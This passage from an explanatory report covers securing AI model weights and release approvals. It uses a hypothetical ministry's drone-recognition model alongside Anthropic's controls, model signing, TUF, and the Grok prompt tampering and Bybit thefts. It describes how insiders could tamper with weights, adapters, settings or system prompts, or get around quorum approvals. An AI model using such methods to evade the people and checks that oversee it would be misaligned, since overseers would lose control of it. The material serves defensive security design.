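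The standard behind these controls, ASL-3, aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and what Anthropic called basic insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights. An update on 14 May 2025 excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. This group includes anyone entitled to use the two-party procedure. The procedure may still stop such a person, but Anthropic didn't promise that its defences as a whole would.

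### Limits on outgoing data

Another control, which Anthropic considers more unusual, is a limit on the rate of outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 Standard. Suppose an attacker can send out 1 megabyte a second without setting off an alarm. Copying 2 terabytes would take

2,000,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 2,000,000 seconds

or about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice. An attacker who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need about six days.

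The limit works even if an attacker has fooled two approvers or taken over the permission software, so it covers some failures of dual control. The limit was preliminary in 2025, and Anthropic expected to lower the permitted rate over time. At 1 megabyte a second, an attacker could copy the ministry's 200-megabyte vehicle model in 200 seconds.

### The dispute over cloud operators

Anthropic runs its models largely on other companies' machines. In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and NVIDIA, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

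Habryka started from the policy's promise to protect weights against corporate espionage teams. Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build their own AI models. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, an espionage team could get nearly unlimited physical access to the machines and read the weights from memory. He thought an attempt was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider one worthwhile in the next year at about 6%.

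Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Habryka asked whether those protections held even against executives at the cloud companies. Clinton pointed to the May 2025 update that excluded sophisticated insiders.

Much of the argument was then about who counts as an insider. Habryka had understood the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 people with the relevant access, and thought a definition that included cloud employees could cover 2,000 to 3,000. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, read it as including people at partner companies who have authorised access to weights, and doubted that there were thousands of them. He conceded that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" instead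 of the weights themselves. He also believed Anthropic was well protected against partners' employees who could reach the machines but had no authorised access, though he wasn't familiar with all the details.

Another commenter defended the cloud companies' technology by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed so that no employee can access customers' data, whatever their privileges. The security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to do to resist them.

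Habryka's reading of the policy is more natural, since few people would call a competitor's executive an insider. The technical question remains open because nobody in the discussion produced evidence about the machines that hold Claude. NCC Group's finding is good evidence of protection against an employee who misuses an administrator's account, but weaker evidence of protection against a team that opens the server, which is the threat Habryka was worried about.

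With threshold encryption and attested release, a cloud company's employees couldn't read weights in storage, and administrators couldn't use a running machine's software to read them. This wouldn't settle the dispute, because the cloud company would still own the building where the machines run.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten controls on weights, including two-party approval, limits on outgoing data, a ban on writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. The report repeats the definition of sophisticated insiders but doesn't specify whether it covers a cloud company's staff.

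The August edition has the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, without identifying which six. Sophisticated insiders and the most capable states remain out of scope, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop them. The company also expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as it makes copying a model through its public service harder.

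Other changes address the excluded group more directly. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. Cutting standing access probably protects better against insiders than adding approvers would, because people with standing access don't need anyone's approval to use those systems.

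Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes a prototype of how the company's work would run on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built the prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". Most of the effort went into measuring how much isolation would slow staff, and the prototype did not include matching physical security.

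Anthropic added physical security of data centres to its goals for July 2027, as it builds more of its own. Owning the data centres would remove the cloud operator from Habryka's scenario, but Anthropic's own staff there would then have physical access, and they would be insiders under any definition.

### RAND's levels and other laboratories

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights gives laboratories a common scale for these goals. Its five security levels describe the attackers that a laboratory could plausibly stop:

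- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professionals looking for easy targets
- Level 3: organised criminals and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states
- Level 5: those states' highest-priority operations, the level that the draft SL5 Standard aims for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends roughly Level 4 for companies whose models could automate the work of large research teams, along with controls that would bind every employee, including the chief executive. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting them on its own.

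METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found promises to secure model weights in the policies of 11 companies. In 2024, OpenAI described a rule much like Anthropic's, under which access to storage containing research weights needs approval from more than one party and lapses unless someone renews it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends security in line with RAND's Levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. Neither OpenAI's access rule nor Google DeepMind's security target is a commitment to split a decryption key among approvers.

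RAND first recommends three simpler measures: keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using TEEs to protect weights in use. The ministry should take these steps before adding a quorum, because a quorum can't protect a copy left on a forgotten server. For Level 5, RAND also wants new hardware that would let people run a model without being able to copy the weights out, much as an HSM lets them use a key without copying it. The ministry's small model might fit in such a device sooner than a trillion-parameter one would.

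## Approving a release and blocking unapproved models

Encryption limits who can read the December weights. The approvers still have to decide whether the ministry should use them, and every drone must be able to reject weights that the approvers didn't approve.

### Publishing and deploying

If a deployed model is faulty, the ministry can replace it, because it still controls the drones. Publishing means giving the weights to people outside the ministry's control, for example by posting them on a public website or handing them to an ally. The recipients can copy the file, and the ministry can't recall the copies.

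Publishing should therefore have a stricter rule. On the earlier assumptions about attacks and absences, a four-of-five rule is about 100 times harder to defeat than three-of-five, but a quorum is available only 92% of the time, compared with 99%. The ministry can usually wait a week to publish, but it may urgently need to replace a faulty model on its drones, so three signatures make more sense for deployment. A compulsory wait of a few days before publication would also give the other approvers time to object.

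In either case, the approvers sign a release manifest, which might look like this:

```
release:          vehicle-model-2026-12
weights:          sha256:3d70...c1f4
label_list:       sha256:a845...09be
settings:         sha256:77e2...5d13
adapters:         none
training_record:  sha256:0b9c...e6a2
test_results:     sha256:f412...8c70
```

The label list turns the model's numbered outputs into words such as "truck". The settings include the minimum confidence score at which the drone reports a launcher.

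### One signature for a folder of files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. It formalised the signature format in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

The format resembles the ministry's approval manifest. The software lists the name and hash of each file in a model's folder, signs the list, and puts the result in a separate signature file, so the model itself doesn't change. In an example from Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), deleting one configuration file from a signed language model made verification fail.

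Signing the whole folder at once also stops someone from combining files that don't belong together. Suppose output 7 means "truck" in the November model and "launcher" in the December model. If each file had its own signature, an attacker could pair the December weights with the November label list, and both signatures would still be valid.

However, the signer can leave files out. An example in the documentation for Sigstore, the open-source signing project that maintains the software, excludes a README file. That is harmless, but the same option could exclude the settings. The ministry's loader should therefore refuse any file that the manifest doesn't list.

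*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing the model during training and checking the signature each time anyone uses it. The timing matters because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, as *Signing ML Artifacts* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025) explains. At the ministry, the training platform would sign the weights as soon as the job finishes. The approvers would sign later, and their software would check that the hash hadn't changed in between.

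NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition. IBM signs its Granite models, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. These companies are still exceptions. The summary of a June conference talk, DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), says that organisations routinely sign and verify containers but almost never AI models.

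### Checking the signature before loading

A model's signature is only useful if the machine checks it before loading the model. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes the model validation operator, a program that adds this check to Kubernetes pods. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

The operator checks only pods with a particular label, so an engineer can avoid the check by leaving the label off. The ministry would need an admission policy that rejects any unlabelled pod with access to weights. Sigstore described the operator as alpha software, and it supported only one verification policy per namespace (a division of a cluster).

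The operator can also repeat the check while a model runs. According to Sigstore's *model validation operator*, a later failure is logged and changes the pod's readiness status, but the container keeps running. Kubernetes normally stops sending requests to a pod that isn't ready. That would protect a web service, but a program that fetches its own images from a queue could keep using the altered weights. The ministry should have such a program stop when the check fails.

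### Getting three approvers to sign

OpenSSF's format doesn't support a quorum. It stores the signature in a Sigstore bundle, and Sigstore's *package v1* requires a bundle that holds a signed manifest to contain exactly one signature. Software must reject any other number. This limit comes from the bundle, since the envelope inside it can hold several signatures. A library for that envelope, documented on pkg.go.dev, has a verifier that takes a threshold.

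The easiest solution is for each approver to make a separate signature file. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lets signers choose the file's name and use a key held in a hardware device. The ministry's loader would run the verification once with each of the five public keys and require at least three to succeed. It must also check that all the signatures cover the same list of files, because one approver might have excluded the settings from theirs. The code that counts the signatures is short, but it needs the same protection as the other enforcement points.

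A threshold signature would also fit because it counts as one signature, but FROST produces a different type of signature from the one the software makes with a private key. A server could instead collect three approvals and then sign with a single key, but anyone who took over the server could release a model alone.

Public model sites generally rely on one signer. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, in which the site signed each model with the uploader's identity and restricted who could sign for an organisation. This stops strangers from posing as Meta, but a single authorised employee can still publish a bad model. Sigstore also records signatures in a permanent public log, which Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents as a way to catch a rogue insider. The log helps a company notice a release it didn't approve, though possibly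 after thousands of people have downloaded it. The ministry would want a private log, since even the dates of its releases could help an enemy.

### The Update Framework

Three signatures on a folder don't show whether the model should still be used. The ministry's November model also has three, and they remain valid even if the ministry has since withdrawn that model because it missed launchers. The signed statement in OpenSSF's format lists files and hashes but has no standard version number or expiry date for a drone to check.

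The Update Framework (TUF) addresses this. It is a specification for software updates that grew out of research into flaws in Linux package managers, and it works with any kind of file, including weights. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys and threshold:

- Root keys sign the list of keys and thresholds for all the roles.
- Targets keys sign the list of approved files and their hashes.
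- Snapshot keys sign the version numbers of the current lists.
- Timestamp keys sign a short, frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the latest.

The ministry would require three of the five approvers' keys for the targets role and at least three for root. It could leave the snapshot and timestamp keys on a server that signs automatically. Someone who broke into that server could hide a new release from the drones for a while, but couldn't make them accept different weights.

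Version numbers prevent an old list of approved models from restoring an old model. Suppose the list containing the December model is version 48. A drone that has received it will reject version 47, whoever signed it. If the December model then performs badly and the ministry wants to return to the November weights, the approvers sign version 49 with the November hash in it.

The drone has to keep the last version number somewhere an attacker can't reset, such as a hardware counter. Otherwise, someone with access to the drone could restore an old copy of its storage, along with the old number.

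An attacker with the server's keys could also sign a snapshot numbered 1,000,000, and the drones would then reject genuine updates as too old. To recover, the ministry replaces the server's keys in a new root file. TUF then requires each device to delete its stored snapshot and timestamp, so it will accept lower version numbers again.

Expiry dates deal with an attacker who blocks updates and keeps presenting the same old files, because the device can tell that something is wrong once the files expire. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these "heartbeats" as by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They are also the hardest part to apply to a drone.

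### A drone that is offline for six weeks

When the drone powers on, a small program that the manufacturer fixed in its processor checks the signature on the boot loader. The boot loader checks the operating system, which checks the program that loads models. This model loader verifies the approvers' signatures, hashes the weights and compares the result with the approved list. An ordinary processor can hash the ministry's 200-megabyte model in about 0.6 seconds. A drone's chip may take longer, but the check can still run at every start.

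Each program in this sequence depends on the one before it. If a single engineer can sign a new operating system, they can install a model loader that skips the check. The ministry therefore needs a quorum to approve the drone's other software as well as its models. Uptane, an update standard for ground vehicles, uses the same four roles as TUF and would be a sensible starting point.

Suppose the approvers sign a list on 1 December that is valid for 60 days, until 30 January. A drone downloads it on 20 December and then spends six weeks offline. It returns on 31 January, one day after its model expired. TUF requires devices to reject expired files during an update, but designers decide how to handle software already installed. If the ministry's loader blocked all expired models, the whole fleet could lose its models on the same day. An enemy could cause this deliberately by keeping three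 approvers from signing a renewal.

The ministry could instead make the approvers' list valid for a year and use the automatic timestamp as a shorter permit. The server would sign a new timestamp every day, each valid for 45 days. The drone that connected on 20 December could then use its model until 3 February, and no approver would have to do anything over the holidays. Someone who stole the server's key could keep renewing the permit, but only until the approvers' list expired.

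However, a withdrawn model can keep running on a disconnected drone for up to 45 days. A shorter permit would reduce this risk but would expire during more long missions. When a permit expires, the loader should turn off automatic recognition and leave the aircraft flyable. The crew would still get video and could identify vehicles themselves.

Expiry also depends on the drone's clock. Many drones set their clocks from satellite signals, which an enemy can fake. Moving the clock forward two months would disable the model, and moving it back would keep an expired one in use. TUF's specification lists wrong clocks among its open questions. The ministry could have drones reject any time earlier than their latest signed timestamp and accept a large jump forward only with a signed message from the ministry.

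To revoke the December model, the approvers sign a new list without it. The change doesn't reach an offline drone until somebody delivers the list, but the list is small enough to send over a slow radio link or carry on a memory stick. If the drone still has the November weights and the new list approves them, it can switch to them without downloading another 200 megabytes.

### Replacing a lost key

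If the test engineer loses the device that holds their signing key, the ministry writes a new root file that replaces the old public key with a new one. If the current root file is version 5, TUF requires the new one to be version 6 and to carry enough signatures to meet the root threshold set in each version.

A drone that has been out of contact since version 3 of the root file downloads versions 4, 5 and 6 in order and checks each against the one before. It ends up with the right keys even if several approvers have changed. The ministry has to keep every old root file available for this to work.

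If all five approvers also hold root keys, with a threshold of three, the ministry can lose two of those keys and still make the replacement. If it loses a third key, it can't produce a root file the drones will accept, and technicians will have to install new keys on each aircraft by hand. It should therefore replace every lost key promptly, even while it still has enough to sign releases.

A stolen key is more dangerous than a lost one because an offline drone keeps accepting its signatures until the drone receives the new root file. The thief would still need two more keys to approve a model. If an attacker obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, TUF's specification advises assuming that the attacker has already installed malware on the affected devices and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

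### New files made from approved weights

Before the weights go onto a drone, engineers may quantise them, which means storing each number less precisely to save memory and time. Going from two bytes per weight to one would shrink the ministry's model from 200 megabytes to 100. The new file has a different hash, so the old signatures don't cover it. The quantised model may also behave differently, because rounding the weights can change the result for a difficult image.

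The Coalition for Secure AI calls for a new signature after quantisation, fine-tuning or any other process that alters a model. An Internet-Draft from Sharif defines a separate signed record for quantised models. The approvers should see test results for the exact file that will run on the drone, since tests of the original could miss errors introduced by the conversion. Checking the conversion is much easier than checking training, because a second engineer can repeat the conversion in minutes with the same software and compare the hashes, provided the software always rounds the same way. If the ministry has three types of drone that need different versions, one release manifest can list all three files, so the approvers sign only once.

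Adapters are harder to notice because they don't change the original file. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, such as the LoRA add-ons used in the subliminal-learning experiments, that a program combines with the model when loading it. Suppose one layer of a model is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of about 16.8 million weights. A small LoRA adapter for this layer might consist of two grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, that are multiplied together to give a full-sized grid of changes to add to the layer. The adapter contains 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the layer, but it can change all 16.8 million weights.

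A loader that hashes only the main file would accept the model with any adapter attached. The sample release manifest therefore includes the line "adapters: none", which the loader has to enforce. If the ministry wants an adapter, for instance to recognise vehicles in snow, the approvers should test and sign that combination of model and adapter.

Changing an ordinary setting can do as much damage. If someone raises the confidence needed to report a launcher from 60% to 95%, the drone may stop reporting most of the launchers it sees, even though the approvers signed its exact weights.

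### Prompts, tools and documents

A language model's behaviour also depends on the text it receives. Suppose the ministry uses one to summarise drone reports for its analysts. A system prompt, the standing instructions that come before each request, specifies what the summaries should include. Anyone who can add "treat launcher reports from the northern sector as false alarms" to it can hide an attack without changing the weights.

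xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had two such incidents in 2025. In February, an employee changed Grok's system prompt without asking anyone, company cofounder Igor Babuschkin told users, as Fortune (2025) reported. The new instruction had Grok ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could read the prompt, and the company reversed the change after they pointed it out.

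In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said, in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who made this change bypassed it.

The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publication and monitoring can shorten an incident by helping people spot the change, as users did in February. Only the checks could prevent one, and only if they cover every way of changing the live prompt. Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that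 the service is using it.

The ministry can handle its system prompt like any other file. The release manifest would include the prompt's hash, and the program that sends requests to the model would not start with a different prompt. The ministry can do the same for the list of tools the model may use, such as a map search, and for the code behind them.

Retrieved documents are harder to approve. If the model looks up vehicle descriptions in a reference library before writing a summary, one false page can mislead it. The approvers could sign each version of a handbook that changes twice a year, but they can't keep up with a stream of field reports that changes every hour. For those reports, the ministry could limit who may add them and have the model cite them, so that an analyst can trace a strange summary back to its source. This is weaker than a quorum, since one person with permission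 to file reports can still influence the model.

### Checking which weights produced an output

A load-time check shows which weights a machine loaded, but an attacker who later gains control of the machine may be able to swap them. In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported a prototype that runs on the company's production systems and checks whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the tokens (pieces of text) that pass between its internal systems, which has already revealed one rare, harmless glitch.

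Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks it can get high assurance without relying on formal proofs alone. It hasn't said how the prototype works or how often it misses a substitution. The prototype is therefore some evidence that such checks can run on a live service, but weaker evidence that they would stop a capable attacker.

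One possible method is to repeat a sample of the work on a trusted machine. The ministry's drones could save 50 random images from each flight, along with the model's raw scores for each type of vehicle. The test engineer would then run the approved weights on the same images and compare the scores. Comparing only labels could miss a sabotaged model that mislabels just one kind of launcher, but its raw scores would probably differ at least slightly on most images. As with spot checks on training, the engineer would have to allow for rounding differences, so a sabotaged model could still pass if its scores differed by less than that allowance.

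The comparison happens after the flight, so it can't prevent the drone from missing a launcher. An attacker who controls the whole drone could also keep a copy of the approved weights and use it to produce the saved scores. It would help if the ministry chose some of the images itself and sent them unannounced during a flight, mixed in with the camera's pictures.

For a language model, the trusted machine should use the approved system prompt as well as the approved weights. If it used whatever prompt the service had recorded, a prompt change like the one to Grok would pass the check, because the approved weights would still have produced every answer.

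## Administrators, emergency overrides and misleading approval screens

Somebody has to install, configure and repair the software that enforces these checks. If the ministry's cluster administrator can edit the list of approvers, requiring three signatures protects against everyone except the administrator. Anyone who can use an emergency procedure alone, or control what the approvers see on their screens, can also get around the requirement.

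### Changing the rules with one signature

If adding an approver takes only one signature, an attacker needs only one accomplice to get a bad job approved, however many signatures the job requires. The ministry's real threshold is therefore the smallest number of people who can change any part of the gate, including the approver list, the required number of signatures and the webhook's code. The May 2025 change to Grok's prompt similarly bypassed xAI's existing review process.

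The ministry should keep these rules in a numbered policy file that takes effect only when three of the five approvers sign it. Each enforcement point would refuse any policy numbered lower than the last one it accepted. In *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) likewise say that, for a gate used by cryptocurrency exchanges, restoring an old copy of a disk must not restore an old policy.

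The threshold for policy changes should stay at three signatures, but every change should wait five days, with notice to all five approvers and to an inspector outside the programme. Three colluding approvers can already start any job, and by changing the policy they could also remove the other two and keep control for good. A four-of-five rule would prevent that, but if two approvers then lost their keys, the ministry couldn't replace them. Suspending a stolen key should take effect at once.

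The webhook itself needs security updates. The ministry can treat each update as a release, with two-person code review and three signatures on the new container's hash. Monthly updates would add 12 rounds of signing a year to the 17 or so that retraining already requires, which seems manageable.

### Five minutes without review

An administrator can also evade a rule by switching it off briefly. Suppose the ministry's repository has required two-person review since revision 200. One night an administrator turns the requirement off, merges revision 341 alone, and turns it back on five minutes later. Anyone who inspects the settings the next morning will find them correct.

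SLSA's continuity rule exposes this, because it restarts a control's period of continuous enforcement after a lapse. The repository has to record where that period began, so two-person review now counts only from revision 342. If the scheduler's policy requires unbroken review since revision 200, it will reject every version of the training code after revision 341, even properly reviewed ones, because they all build on that revision. Training stops until somebody examines revision 341 and a quorum accepts a new starting point.

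SLSA applies this rule only to source code, but the ministry could extend it to the cluster. Each training record would include the hash of the policy in force at the time. If someone disabled the webhook for an hour, the release check would reject any weights saved during that hour and any model trained from them.

The record is only as reliable as the server that writes it. SLSA also allows an organisation to erase part of a repository's history for legal or privacy reasons, and exempts these removals from the continuity rule. It recommends that each removal require an administrator and at least one other trusted person. The ministry should require its usual three signatures for each removal and log it permanently on a different server, because someone could hide revision 341 by erasing it.

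### The administrators who remain

No signature requirement eliminates the need to trust administrators. The webhook runs on Kubernetes, which runs on an operating system, which runs on a machine whose disk somebody can replace. If one level requires a quorum, the people who control the level below may still be able to bypass it.

The ministry can divide administrators' power. The people who run the cluster should have no access to the log or the credential service, so that the service can still deny data to an unapproved job. The ministry can also require two people with different keys to open the server room. Syed and colleagues warn that shared administrator credentials or recovery secrets can turn nominally separate services into a single point of failure. For example, if one backup system holds the passwords for both the cluster and the credential service, whoever runs the backups controls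 both.

Identity systems need similar care because the help desk can reset accounts. The enforcement points should check signatures against the public keys in the signed policy and ignore the approvers' login accounts, so that an attacker who resets an approver's password still can't sign approvals. An approver who loses a key would have to appear in person before two colleagues, who would ask the quorum to add the new key.

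The processor manufacturer and whoever maintains the building still pose some risk. For a ministry, reducing the number of people who can single-handedly defeat the gate from a dozen to one or two, each of whom would leave physical traces, would be a large improvement.

### Borg's emergency flag

Even a well-designed approval check will sometimes block something urgent, so Google lets developers override the check on Borg with an emergency flag if they submit a written justification. The system logs the job, the justification and a reference to a snapshot of the code, then notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The process that checks running jobs at least once a day also looks for jobs started this way.

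Google reasons that restoring a failed service comes first, and that the fix may be code nobody has had time to review. The flag also lets work continue if the approval check breaks.

Google's description mentions no second approver. The flag makes misuse easy to discover but doesn't prevent it. That can be reasonable for a web service, where engineers can often undo a bad change within minutes. It is less reasonable for the ministry, because a drone could fly a mission with a sabotaged model before the security team had read the alert.

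### A two-person override

The ministry could instead let two of its five approvers act in an emergency. The table again uses a 2% chance that each approver is compromised and a 90% chance that each is available.

| Approvers needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough | Chance that enough are available |
|---|---|---|
| One of five, with alerts | 0.096 | 0.99999 |
| Two of five | 0.0038 | 0.9995 |
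| Three of five, no override | 0.00008 | 0.991 |

A two-person override is 25 times harder to abuse than a one-person override, and it reduces the chance of having too few approvers available from about 1 in 120 under the normal three-of-five rule to 1 in 2,200. But it is about 50 times easier to abuse than the normal rule. Because an attacker can use the override without waiting for an emergency, the ministry effectively has a two-of-five rule if two people can do everything that three can.

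The override must therefore allow less than a normal approval. Two approvers might be able to put a new model on the drones, but not start a training job, publish weights or change the policy. All five approvers would get an immediate alert, and the model would stop working after 48 hours unless a third approver signed. Each drone's permit, which already limits how long the drone can use a model offline, could enforce the time limit.

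### Speed and habit

The military argument for overrides is serious. If an enemy starts covering its launchers with a new kind of netting, the drones may miss them, and people may die while an officer phones a third approver for an updated model. A commander could reasonably prefer a model that only two people have approved to one that can't detect the launchers.

Such cases should be rare, though. Retraining takes 30 hours, so waiting an hour for signatures adds about 3% to the total time. The approvers also have more than a day's notice that a release is coming. If the current model is faulty, the crew can switch to an older approved model or turn off automatic recognition. The override matters only when a new model is ready, the drones need it immediately and fewer than three approvers are reachable.

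Stopping should be easier than starting, so any one approver should be able to halt a job or suspend a model, using a procedure the ministry has rehearsed. When thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the company reported losing valuable time because staff had to work out how to revoke access during the attack (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*). The power to stop must not include the power to choose a replacement. Syed and colleagues similarly warn against letting an emergency pause become a way to transfer funds. A malicious stop could still leave crews without recognition at a bad moment, so the previous approved model should replace a suspended one where possible.

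The greater danger of an override is that people get used to it. A unit that once received a model in ten minutes will want the next one as quickly, and the approvers will find it awkward to refuse. If 4 of the year's 17 releases use the override, almost a quarter have skipped the normal rule, even if every justification sounded sensible. The full quorum should review each use within a week. More than one or two uses a year would suggest that the ministry needs another approver or a more reliable way to reach the existing ones.

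Standing exceptions need even more attention because people forget them. Google allows some services to opt out of the check before deployment, given an adequate justification, and in rare cases to turn off the whole system. In May 2025, Anthropic was trying to reduce the exceptions to its own controls and planned to measure better whether staff resolved them on time. It did not say how many there were. The ministry could give every exception an owner and an expiry date, so that it lapses unless renewed with three new signatures.

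### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until the attack on Binance, according to *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026).

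The money stolen from Bybit was in a wallet that required at least three authorised people to sign each transaction, and the signers did sign the transaction that led to the theft. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the signers used a website run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}, which the attackers had altered through a developer's computer. The site worked normally for other customers. When Bybit's signers went to approve a routine transfer, the site displayed that transfer but sent them a different transaction to sign. That transaction replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one from the attackers, which let them empty it.

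The signers had separate hardware devices that could have revealed the switch, but according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without verifying its full details there. Rivas and colleagues also describe this as blind signing, but they point out that the details were hard for a person to read and that Bybit had made a similar, legitimate transaction in January. A fairly careful person could have made the same mistake.

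Bybit reported that outside investigators found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The attackers needed neither a break-in nor the signers' keys, because all the signers relied on the same website, and one compromised supplier was enough to deceive the whole quorum. Requiring five signatures instead of three would have made no difference if the two additional signers had used the same site.

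The Binance attackers also apparently stole no keys. They reached an internal service that could submit withdrawals, and Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that a private key had leaked. Syed and colleagues conclude more generally that a quorum can approve a malicious request if every member trusts the same compromised approval service.

### A device that reads the manifest itself

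The ministry's approvers could fall for the same trick. Suppose an approver's laptop displays the December manifest and sends its hash to a hardware key, which signs whatever hash it receives. Someone who controls the laptop can display one manifest and send the key the hash of another. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) makes this argument about cryptocurrency wallets and concludes that the signing device needs its own display.

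The device has to receive the whole manifest, which is about a kilobyte, calculate the hash from that file and display the file's contents. Displaying only the hash would achieve little, because the approver could compare its 64 characters only with the laptop's screen. If the laptop sends a different manifest, the approver will see its contents on the device.

Syed and colleagues require signers to work from the exact data they will sign and to refuse anything they can't fully interpret. Their prototype rejected 1,200 invalid requests and accepted 3,000 valid ones, but these were synthetic records in a simple format, so the test didn't cover the difficult step of interpreting real transactions. That step is much easier for the ministry because a training manifest has a fixed list of fields. European payment rules already impose a weaker version of this requirement. The code that authorises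 a payment must be specific to its amount and recipient, and becomes invalid if either changes.

The device should also separate routine approvals from changes of control. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, capable only of ordinary transfers, could have shown Bybit's signers something readable and might have prevented the theft. The ministry could give each approver one key for training jobs and another for policy changes. A deceived approver could then still approve a bad job, but couldn't accidentally hand over control of the approver list.

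### What the screen could show

A manifest is readable as text, but a line such as "dataset: sha256:e7a2...90d4" means nothing to a person. The device has to translate it. Comparing the manifest with the last one the approver signed would keep the summary short:

```
TRAINING JOB 2026-0117
Submitter:         engineer-14
Code:              4 lines changed, 2 reviewers
Settings:          minimum image size 32 -> 64 pixels
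Images:            6,200 added, 140 removed
Relabelled:        310 (launcher -> truck: 48)
Launchers used:    2,100 (last job: 9,000)
Starting weights:  unchanged
Limits:            30 hours, 3 restarts, no network
```

The device can check some of these lines itself. The settings file is small, so the laptop can send it with the manifest. The device hashes the file, confirms that the hash matches the manifest and displays the changed values.

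A handheld device can't store a million images of 2 megabytes each, but it can check the list of changes against the old and new Merkle roots without them. If each image keeps its place in the tree, the laptop only has to supply the changed records and their supporting hashes, roughly 4 megabytes for 6,650 changes. The device can then count the relabelled launchers without trusting the laptop.

Other lines depend on signatures from other systems. The repository attests to the two reviewers, and the number of launchers used comes from a short trial run on the training platform. The device should verify these signatures and show when one is missing. It should omit the manifest's "purpose" line or mark it as the submitter's own words, because a description like "December retraining" is just as reassuring on a bad job as on a good one.

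Comparing each job only with the previous one would miss slow changes. If someone relabelled 48 launchers before every retraining, they would relabel 816 in a year, but no summary would look much worse than the one before. The device could also compare the current dataset each quarter with the one from a year earlier.

An error in the software that produces the summary would also mislead all five approvers at once. The cryptocurrency industry faces the same problem on a larger scale. In May 2026 a group of wallet developers and security firms launched an open standard for readable descriptions of Ethereum transactions. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) explains that anyone can contribute a description, independent reviewers attest to its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust. Because the ministry has only a few kinds of manifest, it could have two versions of the software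 written separately and run them on devices from different manufacturers. If two approvers see different summaries of the same manifest, they should stop and find out why.

### Whether the approvers would notice

Some evidence suggests that readable summaries help people make correct approval decisions. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, asked 128 cryptocurrency users to approve or reject six simulated requests. Half saw an ordinary wallet screen, and the others also saw a plain-language summary with a coloured risk rating. The summary raised the share of correct decisions from 67.9% to 84.2%. Approvals of a deceptive phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%, and those of a request for unlimited spending fell from 36.5% to 9.8%.

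Even with the summary, more than one person in six approved the phishing request. If the ministry's five approvers made mistakes independently and at those rates, the chance that at least three would sign a bad manifest would be about 20% with the ordinary screen and 4% with the summary. Trained approvers with an hour to spend should do better than paid volunteers with no money at stake. But five people reading the same summary will tend to miss the same things, so their mistakes wouldn't be independent.

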